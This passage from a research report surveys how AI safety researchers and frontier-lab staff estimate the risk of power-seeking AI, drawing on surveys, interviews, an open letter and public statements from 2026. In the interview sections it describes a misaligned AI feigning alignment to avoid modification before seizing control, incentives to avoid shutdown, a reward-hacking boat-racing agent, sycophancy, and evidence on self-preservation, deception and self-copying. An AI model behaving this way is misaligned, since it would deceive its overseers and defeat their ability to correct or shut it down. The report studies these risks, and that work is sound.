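The product also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if nobody had a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower limit, and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post in which he shared the report, argued that defining the danger narrowly moves some risks into another category and lowers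 the estimate. This could give readers a false sense of security, the commenter said, unless they also see an estimate for AI risk in general.

Soares objected to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, which lists things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Soares thinks it more natural to list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If people avoid extreme probabilities, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in either list makes the outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or survival.

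A single overall number can hide how many separate things have to happen. Carlsmith tried to check his answer by reducing the argument from six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because he was so used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Multiplying the answers of a group can introduce a different error. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith reported on a project in which superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, assessed the same premises. Their median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%. This can happen even if every forecaster is consistent, because the median answers to different premises may come from different people.

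### Where Summit attendees wanted more resources

Summit attendees surveyed in 2026 gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They weren't asked to divide that figure among causes, but they did rate whether the community working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers "on the current margin", using a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

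Work on AI-enabled human takeover got the strongest support, with a mean of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more spent on it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future go well rather than just avoid disaster, averaged +0.51. Work on misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

That last figure is close to zero. With 59 respondents, it amounts to a net total of about eight points, which could mean that eight more people answered "less" than "more". The average also hides a split by when respondents expected AGI. Those who expected an even chance of it by 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on addressing misaligned AI takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards spending less. The survey doesn't establish why, but people who expect AGI later may think there is enough time for existing alignment research to succeed, or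 the two groups may belong to different intellectual circles.

The question behind the −0.14 was about the next unit of resources, whose value depends on how much a problem already gets, so the score isn't evidence that attendees consider power-seeking AI a small risk. Suppose a community spends $90 million a year on misaligned AI and $5 million on preventing coups. A donor who thinks misaligned AI is three times as dangerous might still give the next million to preventing coups, because the best projects there have no funding yet.

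Some attendees reasoned this way. One wrote that all the dangers on the list were extremely important and deserved much more support, so the answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Another wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it anyway. Similarly, the organisers' summary of the memos that attendees wrote for the event describes broad agreement that the risks from aligned AI, such as permanent authoritarian rule, "could be equally important to alignment" and deserve much more attention. People who say this want those risks to be taken as seriously as misalignment, which they already take very seriously.

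Attendees also chose up to three sub-fields they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen, while advocacy and policy work were near the top. These choices don't show how attendees rank the dangers either, because laws and public campaigns can reduce the risks of both power-seeking AI and coups. One attendee listed information security, biosecurity and nuclear security as the ways to avoid takeover.

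A critic who commented on the results pointed out that the question was ambiguous, because "on the current margin" could mean at least two things. Some respondents may have imagined that the whole field was growing, so they could answer "more" for every danger. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where giving more to one danger means answering "less" for at least one other. Misaligned AI takeover is an obvious place to take money from if it already receives a lot. A score slightly below zero could therefore reflect a mixture of people who wanted more for everything and people who were balancing a budget.

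The same critic thought the event's reading material had influenced the answers. Several widely read memos by well-known people argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put some of them on the reading list. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably completed the survey before reading any of them. Without knowing who read which memos and when, we can't tell how much the memos affected the answers.

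### Can the figures be combined?

It is tempting to work out the risk from power-seeking AI by taking an overall probability from one survey and a share from another. For a single person, the calculation is sound:

P(catastrophe from power-seeking AI) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(power-seeking was the cause | AI catastrophe)

A researcher who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance, and thinks power-seeking would be the cause half the time, should put the risk from power-seeking AI at 10%.

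For groups, the calculation can go badly wrong even when every answer comes from the same survey. If one researcher, Cara, thinks there is a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe and another, Dev, thinks there is a 2% chance, their mean is 26%. If one of them gives power-seeking AI a 90% share of the danger and the other gives it a 10% share, the mean share is 50%. Multiplying the two means gives 13%, but the right answer depends on which researcher gave which share.

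| | Cara's risk from power-seeking AI | Dev's | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara gives it a 90% share, Dev 10% | 45% | 0.2% | 22.6% |
| Cara gives it a 10% share, Dev 90% | 5% | 1.8% | 3.4% |

Combining figures from different surveys adds further problems. Multiplying the Summit's 25% by the 50% share in the scenario survey gives 12.5%, but different people answered the two surveys, more than five years apart, and the Summit's figure wasn't limited to catastrophes caused by AI.

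Clarke and his colleagues, by contrast, asked the same people for both an overall probability and the shares. They could multiply each respondent's two answers and take the median of the results, but their published summary doesn't include this calculation. Multiplying the median overall probability, about 10%, by the median share for the three misaligned AI scenarios, 50%, gives about 5%. As with Cara and Dev, the true figure could be well above or below that.

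## What reasons do researchers give in interviews?

Safety researchers who fear power-seeking AI have mostly explained their concern with arguments about how very capable systems would behave, because there were few examples from real systems when they were interviewed. They disagreed most about whether AI systems will have long-term goals of their own. The most recent interviews, from 2025, were about a different worry, that AI systems will automate AI research. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 considered this one of the most severe risks from AI.

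### Who took part

Hadshar interviewed six people for her 2023 review, and they talked mainly about evidence. The 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* talked about how AI might go wrong and what the field should do about it. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, only a handful of whom worked on alignment. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the 2025 interviews. Field also ran the 2025 questionnaire for AI experts.

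| Interviews | Date | Who took part | How the interviewers found them | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | February to March 2022 | 97 AI researchers | 92 at random from submissions to two big conferences, 5 by recommendation | Are two arguments for AI risk valid? |
| Hadshar | 2023 | 6 researchers working on AI risk | Contacts at AI companies, safety organisations and universities | How likely is extinction, and what is the best evidence? |
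| *Big Picture AI Safety* | March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 safety experts | Chosen for varied views and backgrounds, seniority and ease of contact | How might AI cause an existential catastrophe, and what would prevent it? |
| Field and colleagues | August to September 2025 | 25 AI researchers | Papers, conference workshops, contacts and recommendations | Will AI automate AI research, and how dangerous would that be? |

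None of these groups is a representative sample. AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* acknowledges that Hadshar's interviewees had an incentive to see the evidence as stronger than it is, because they worked on reducing AI risk. Many of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* criticised MIRI, but the interviewer approached several people there and found nobody available. Gates's invitations didn't mention AI safety, so the topic shouldn't have put sceptics off, but very few people replied, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% took part.

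### Why AI might take control

The most common disaster scenario in *Big Picture AI Safety* was takeover by a misaligned AI system, which seven of the 17 interviewees accepted at least to some degree. In the usual version, the system may pretend to share its operator's goals so that nobody modifies it before it seizes control.

Adam Gleave, a safety researcher, answered the common objection that a computer program couldn't take over the world by asking what a thousand copies of yourself could do if they worked constantly. For comparison, he guessed that no more than 100 people had built Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Nora Belrose, another interviewee, thought that if a takeover did happen, a military AI system would carry it out, since it would already have access to weapons.

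To explain why an AI system would try to take power, interviewees usually appealed to instrumental convergence. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind told Hadshar that this was a very clear argument and that similar effects are visible in corporations. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she put the chance that AI causes extinction within 15 years at about 10% and said misaligned power-seeking was the threat that worried her most. But she considered the evidence for power-seeking quite uncertain. She based about 60% of her view on conceptual arguments and 40% on examples, though she admitted she was more or less making up these numbers.

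In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton, of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at between 1% and 10%. He attributed only about half of the existential risk from AI to misalignment, and thought misuse and other dangers mattered too. He found the general argument that AI will become very powerful more persuasive than any specific story about what would happen next.

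A third researcher, an anonymous computer science professor on the alignment team of a major AI company, was far more worried. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* reports this person's estimates as a 25% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of permanent human disempowerment by 2100. The professor argued that competition gradually turns any species' descendants into something alien, and that AI will greatly speed this up. In the professor's view, only a permanent totalitarian state could stop the process, and that would also be terrible. This argument doesn't require any AI system to plan a takeover, so we can't treat the 85% as an estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI.

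### Why some safety researchers doubt it

Two of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* explicitly rejected the takeover story. One was Alex Turner, co-author of the 2021 theorem about keeping options open. He said that people once imagined AI systems as genies that would take every request too literally, but that language models have turned out to interpret requests sensibly. If you ask one for a short program that prints a cute message whenever you log in, it usually writes what you had in mind, even if you don't spell out every condition.

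This is good evidence that AI systems can understand what people want. It is weaker evidence that they will always try to do it, since a system that was only pretending to be aligned would also write the program. Turner replies that it would be very weird for such a system to spontaneously plot to kill everyone.

Krakovna thought that language models might not naturally develop long-term goals, without which an AI system has no reason to seek power. It is also hard to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or following learned habits that happen to lead towards it. She mentioned sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters its users by agreeing with them. She thought this was probably just a habit that training had reinforced, although it could be described as a bid for influence.

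Several interviewees expected AI to cause a disaster in some way other than a takeover. Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1%, but gave a 5% chance that AI permanently concentrates wealth and power in a small elite. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems in banking and law would fail to follow social and legal rules, causing people to lose trust in these institutions and the economy to collapse. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running the economy so well without us that humans are confined to something like a wildlife reserve, perhaps Australia. In his scenario, humanity loses control of its future without a coup.

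The AI researchers Gates spoke to in 2022 were less convinced than the safety specialists. Gates argued that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers called it valid at some point in the conversation. Those who rejected the second argument mostly replied that designers wouldn't give an AI system an objective that led to such behaviour, or that humans or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen researchers said misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment.

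### What evidence they had

Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, which is one step in the argument. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. It did not try to gain power, however. Hadshar found weaker evidence, from demonstrations, that systems can learn the wrong goal even when they are trained with correct rewards. In one demonstration, researchers trained an agent only on mazes with cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner.

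She found a few examples of power-seeking in simple simulated worlds and no convincing ones in the real world. Some language models had given answers that expressed willingness to gain resources or avoid shutdown, but they may have been imitating text from their training data.

Her interviewees attributed this to the limits of the systems at the time. Hilton discussed the story of an AI system that takes over the world to fetch a coffee. He said that nobody had seen an error like that, which was to be expected because the systems of 2023 couldn't reason at that level. Krakovna similarly thought that the systems weren't goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking.

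They may have been right that power-seeking appears only in more capable systems, but the lack of examples in weak ones is then nearly useless as evidence, because we would also expect to see none if power-seeking never appears at all. The anonymous professor agreed with critics that the evidence was weaker than governments usually require before adopting expensive policies, but was convinced anyway, partly because other accomplished people were worried and the counterarguments seemed so poor.

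More evidence has appeared since then, and Hadshar's interviewees might give different answers today. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions new research on AI behaviour that undermines human control, but still describes the assessment of this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers have evidence about separate abilities. For example, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines self-preservation, strategic deception and self-copying, all of which would help a system seek power.

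### Automating AI research

Field and colleagues asked about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of the most advanced models. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected such systems to emerge gradually. Coding assistants would first make human researchers faster, later systems would handle parts of a project by themselves, and eventually AI would run the whole research cycle. If each generation of AI then built a better one more quickly, this could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly without human help.

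Eighteen interviewees were concerned because automation would amplify every other risk from AI. Seventeen feared that regulators, institutions and researchers couldn't keep up. Six mentioned the power that the first company or country to automate research might gain over everyone else. (Field and colleagues write in their abstract that power concentration was among the most frequent concerns, but their own counts don't support this.)

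Many of them may still have ultimately feared power-seeking AI. Faster research might produce power-seeking systems before anyone knows how to control them, and it might also give one company the obedient AI it needs to seize power. So a researcher who worries only about AI takeover and one who worries only about coups could both call automation one of the most severe risks. The interviewers asked how automation compared with other AI risks, but did not ask separately about power-seeking.

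The figure of 20 out of 25 may also be higher than it would be among AI researchers in general. Fifteen interviewees were found through searches for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, or through workshops on related topics. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts, some made at a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. In the interview script, the questions about risk came after questions about intelligence explosions and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves faster than humans can follow. This could have made the danger seem more vivid.

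### Companies and universities

The interviewees included seven researchers at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

Much of the disagreement was about originality. Fifteen interviewees, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to identify the valuable ones. AI systems tend to learn what is typical of their data, so they may be especially bad at finding the exceptional ideas. Eleven interviewees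 also mentioned limits on computing power, though some thought engineers could overcome them.

All the company researchers said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work and their leaders encouraged it. Academics described a culture in which scepticism shows that you know your subject and talking about an intelligence explosion can make you look like a crackpot. One former company researcher thought that people inside the companies had seen more, and that they remembered what the models were like two years earlier and which predictions of failure had turned out to be wrong.

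That is a reason to take company researchers seriously, but their views may also reflect self-selection and incentives. Interviewees at the companies acknowledged that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. We can't tell from the interviews how much of the difference comes from these factors and how much from better information. Some interviewees also didn't fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a researcher at a frontier company expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

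### Which safeguards they favoured

The interviewers asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a major response from companies or governments if AI crosses them. For example, a treaty might forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human approval. Interviewees were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw problems with them.

The limit is hard to define. "Autonomous self-improvement" is close to what people fear but hard to measure, while a score on a particular test is easy to measure but may have little to do with the danger. One company researcher said verification could also be a nightmare. And a government may set the limit so early that it bans something useful, or so late that it no longer helps. A former company researcher still saw some value in such a crude rule, calling it "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

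Many of those who doubted red lines preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Transparency would matter most if companies kept their best systems to themselves. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear opinion, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend. A company might gain more by using scarce computing power for its own research than by selling access to customers, and selling access would also help its competitors. But AI companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

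It isn't clear how many interviewees supported transparency. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all of them favoured it, but in the results they report only five who clearly preferred it to fixed limits. Both could be true, since someone can favour transparency without preferring it to fixed limits, but no published count supports "almost all".

### What would change their minds

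Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's views about automated research, and 22 of the 25 interviews include an answer. The most common answers were about coding. A professor gave the example of an AI system that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. A researcher at a frontier company was watching the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and considered tasks that take a person 40 hours an important milestone. The PhD student who doubted that AI could have original ideas would be impressed if it invented a new training method and showed that it worked on a large model.

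AI has improved quickly since these interviews, so some of the tests may already be out of date. The tests also measure what AI can do, and a system could pass all of them without trying to gain power. Someone who expects capable AI to remain obedient would have no reason to change their mind if a system passed them.

Turner did describe evidence about motives and intentions, saying he would have taken the takeover story more seriously if language models had needed exhaustive instructions to avoid misreading simple requests. Krakovna's uncertainty suggests also testing whether more advanced systems consistently pursue goals over long periods. Experiments would be less likely to change the anonymous professor's view, because the professor agreed with Hadshar that details of what current systems can do had little bearing on it.

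### What a count of interviewees means

Seven of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* accepted the takeover story, two rejected it, and eight are in neither group. The interviewer didn't cover every topic with every person, and warns that people who aren't in a count may still hold the view. Depending on what those eight think, the share of interviewees who accept the story could be anywhere from 41% to 88%, so it would be wrong to report that 41% of safety researchers expect an AI takeover.

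Even with the exact figure, we couldn't infer what proportion of the field accepts the story, because the interviewer looked for a variety of opinions. That is a good way to discover objections, but it probably makes them look more common than they are.

The same problem arises with a single interview. In 2019 Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, told AI Impacts there was about a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, the write-up of the interview, called this estimate unusually high. A commenter objected that the write-up gave no evidence of what other safety researchers thought, and worried that people would repeat the claim as if it were established.

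An interview can also change the opinions it is supposed to record. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation, and 24 said yes. The proportion was probably lower among all 97 interviewees, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have been persuaded.

Interviews are good for finding out what people mean by their answers. Turner, one of the two experts who rejected the takeover story, still thinks an AI system could take over if a human told it to. Belrose also thinks a takeover is possible, but is more worried about inequality. If a questionnaire had asked only whether AI could take over the world, both might have ticked "yes", alongside people who expect it to happen.

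## What is known about the views of staff at frontier AI companies?

Nobody appears to have published a survey that sampled safety staff at frontier AI companies from a known list and asked them how likely a catastrophe is. The public evidence consists of a letter that more than a thousand employees signed, a few personal estimates and a series of filmed interviews. It shows that some senior safety researchers at the companies think AI has at least a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, but not what share of their colleagues agree.

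### The missing survey

Bensinger's 2021 survey reached some people at OpenAI, and the 2025 interviews about automating AI research included seven researchers at frontier companies, but neither was a sample of safety staff.

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports employees who want to report concerns about AI, runs a survey open to anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It asks what concerns employees might raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their employers deal with concerns. AIWI's description of the questions doesn't mention the probability of a catastrophe. An earlier survey, described on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, was also about the barriers that potential whistleblowers face.

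AIWI's precautions show why a better survey would be difficult. It advises people not to use a work device, lets them withhold their employer's name, and asks about details only an insider would know to catch impostors. Nervous employees need this sort of protection, but it makes it hard to calculate a response rate for each company. A company could solve the problem by giving an independent pollster a list of its safety staff, but none seems to have done so.

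### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can say exactly how much this will speed up progress. They think society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI more closely (quoted in Reece, 2026). They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to create technical and political tools that let people "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated (quoted by the blogger Willison).

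This is a fairly cautious policy request. The signatories don't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) points out. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Some later coverage made the request sound stronger. In September, the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* said the signatories had urged the government to coordinate a global slowdown.

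As with AE Studio's question about a pause, we can't tell from people's support for the request how likely they think AI takeover is. Some might want the tools mainly because they fear AI-enabled coups or engineered viruses. A person who thinks takeover has an 80% chance of happening might refuse to sign because they want an immediate ban.

The people who did sign the letter have expressed very different views. One signatory, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, thought in 2019 that there was about a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, though he may have changed his mind since. Another, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic six weeks after the letter came out and accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

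On the day of publication, the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of all signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 18 | 2% |

A day later, the number of signatories had grown to 1,224, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Willison gives 1,324.

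Many of the signatories are not safety researchers, or researchers of any kind. The list includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It also includes a recruiter, a content producer, a labour economist and an account executive for public-sector customers. Well-known safety researchers also signed, including Krakovna and Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic. But many people gave no job title, or only "Member of Technical Staff", which doesn't specify what they work on, so we can't count the safety researchers from the list alone.

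An earlier letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2024), had only 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. All were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation and mentioned loss of control and human extinction among the dangers, but they gave no probabilities either.

### Why the signatures don't give a percentage

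It would be easy to read the table as showing that Anthropic's staff are nearly three times as worried as Google's. But the share of employees who signed is a fraction:

share who signed = number who signed ÷ number who could have signed

The list gives the number of signatories but not the number of eligible employees, which is needed to calculate the share who signed. For example, 500 signatories would be 25% of 2,000 eligible employees but only 5% of 10,000. It is also unclear who counts as eligible. One Google signatory is a security officer at Google Cloud, so the right total for Google might be its entire workforce or only the staff of Google DeepMind.

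The share of safety researchers who signed is even harder to estimate, because neither the number who signed nor the total number of safety researchers is available. If 500 people signed at a company with 100 safety researchers and 2,000 other employees, the signers could include all of the safety researchers or none of them.

Even the correct percentage would only measure willingness to sign. Some people who didn't sign may never have seen the letter, or may have agreed with most of it but disliked one sentence. Some signers may have signed because it was comfortable. Thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day, and an Anthropic employee could see the chief executive's name near the top, which made it much safer to sign than a letter criticising their employer.

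The signatures show that at least 867 people were willing to say under their own names that the world may need a way to slow down AI. This is evidence against the claim that only outsiders worry about the pace of development.

### The estimates of September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so he was not a safety researcher. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He didn't give a probability, and "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

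Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

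In a follow-up, Hubinger said that current models pose "low" risk. He worries instead about superintelligence that arises when AI systems repeatedly build better successors. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic also rated the risk from its models as low, but was less confident about this than before.

Hubinger's two views are consistent because his 10% is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. Quoting that figure as the danger from today's chatbots would misrepresent him, as would quoting the word "low" as his overall opinion. The Los Angeles Times article correctly reported his time limit as "within the next decade", but the summary at the top said "this decade", which would leave only about four years.

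Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that may outperform them), also backed Coxon. He wrote that developers believe AI could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If true, the link with seniority matters because senior staff have access to more information and make more of the decisions, but it is one manager's impression of his colleagues.

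People at OpenAI were less specific. Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed how much is at stake, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, had posted hours before Coxon that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes him as answering, "I'm honestly not sure". His uncertainty is also an opinion, but a list of people who gave numbers would omit it.

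Paul Christiano, the safety researcher behind two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in the same week. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, quotes his view that there is a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a later series of public lectures, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if we built AI as fast and as easily as we could. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he hopes we will do better, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He was speaking for himself, not for the OpenAI Foundation.

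### Palisade's filmed interviews

Later in September, the nonprofit Palisade Research released videos of current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports that Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 of them. The only interviewee it links to Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, who had already left, so the series seems to have included no current employee of Anthropic, the company with the most signatures on the July letter.

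Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, gave no number, saying it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or leave us "maybe all dead". Both are quoted in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post.

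The highest figure came from Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that he also compared the odds to a coin toss, but he was talking about human extinction, while Christiano was talking about AI takeover if we build AI as fast as possible.

Palisade doesn't claim that its interviewees are representative. According to SMARTmania's summary of the project's FAQ, Palisade approached people through its contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The overrepresentation matters less here, since this report is about safety researchers, but the first two matter a lot. Palisade also says in the FAQ that it broadly agrees with Coxon, and a researcher who thinks he is wrong has little reason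 to be interviewed on camera by Palisade. SMARTmania doesn't report how many people declined, or how Palisade chose which 12 interviews to publish first.

The table compares the numerical estimates from people with some connection to a frontier company. Amodei gave his estimate in an earlier interview, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* mentions.

| Person | Position in September 2026 | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit or condition |
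|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist at Resolution, formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation board member, formerly at OpenAI | About 50% | AI takeover | If we build AI as fast and as easily as we can |
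| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |

Only Hubinger and Nanda are safety researchers who currently work at a frontier company, and both gave only a minimum figure. "More than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, so we can't average the two answers or compare them properly with the 25% median from the Summit on Existential Security.

The outcomes also differ from the one this report covers, since humans might survive an AI takeover, and a terrorist could use AI to cause extinction without one. Hubinger's remarks about alignment suggest that he was mostly thinking of misaligned AI. Nanda's quoted figure doesn't separate misaligned AI from human misuse of AI.

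Former safety staff also include sceptics. Heidy Khlaaf, once a safety engineer at OpenAI and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". She also disputed that AI could easily take control of nuclear weapons, saying that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Nobody knows how many of her former colleagues agree with her, for the same reason as with Hubinger.

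### What staff gain and lose by speaking

Employees of these companies often own shares or options and can lose money if they frighten investors or invite strict regulation, which gives them a reason to play down the danger. Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before a stock market listing that, according to Axios, could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers do play down the danger, choosing sensible-sounding words for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate the concern inside the companies, but outsiders cannot check private conversations.

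Critics suspect commercial motives behind the warnings. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the messages could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public. Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound very powerful. The Los Angeles Times mentions another theory, that the biggest companies want regulation because it would hinder new competitors.

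These theories are more plausible for some statements than for others. An executive who calls for regulation might be serving the company's interests. It is harder to see how Anthropic benefited when Coxon said it wasn't acting responsibly, and *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that Coxon walked away from his stock options. Hubinger kept his job but told millions of people that his employer has no plan for its most important safety problem. Axios notes that some people saw this as clever fear marketing and others as a nightmare for the company's communications staff.

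When Palisade raised the subject, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said that viewers should definitely be suspicious of what she says, because the lab pays her.

Making a sacrifice to state a belief is good evidence of sincerity, but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct. Not every resignation reflects a fear of AI takeover. Alex Turner, who rejected the takeover story in *Big Picture AI Safety*, left Google DeepMind this year. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* connects his departure with "killer drones", which is a worry about what people will do with AI.

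Researchers can stay at a frontier AI company and still be very worried about the danger. A common objection is that they would quit if they really believed the danger was so high, but many of them have an answer. The journalist Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that people in the industry widely believe somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do, so one worried person or company dropping out won't prevent it. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Irving is more critical of the companies themselves, which he thinks exaggerate how much they need everyone else to slow down first.

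Researchers at these companies may have seen unreleased models or unreported incidents, but confidentiality usually prevents them from describing them. When one of these researchers puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, readers can't tell whether the figure rests on unpublished evidence or on published arguments.

Employees also have reason to be careful about criticizing their employers. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and they feared losing equity they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI has since said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never will, whatever they signed. In October 2026 it fired three safety researchers and, according to thezvi's *AI #190*, gave no good explanation. The dismissals may have had nothing to do with the researchers' opinions, but colleagues who don't know the reason may still say less.

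All this affects which opinions reach the public. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, of whom 20 put the risk of extinction above 10% and 80 put it below 1%. If five of the worried researchers post about it and only one of the others replies, the public hears from five worried researchers and one calm one, even though the calm researchers outnumber the worried ones four to one. If the numbers were reversed, but most of the 80 worried researchers kept quiet to protect their jobs and shares, the public could still hear from five worried researchers and one calm one.

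## Do other experts agree with them?

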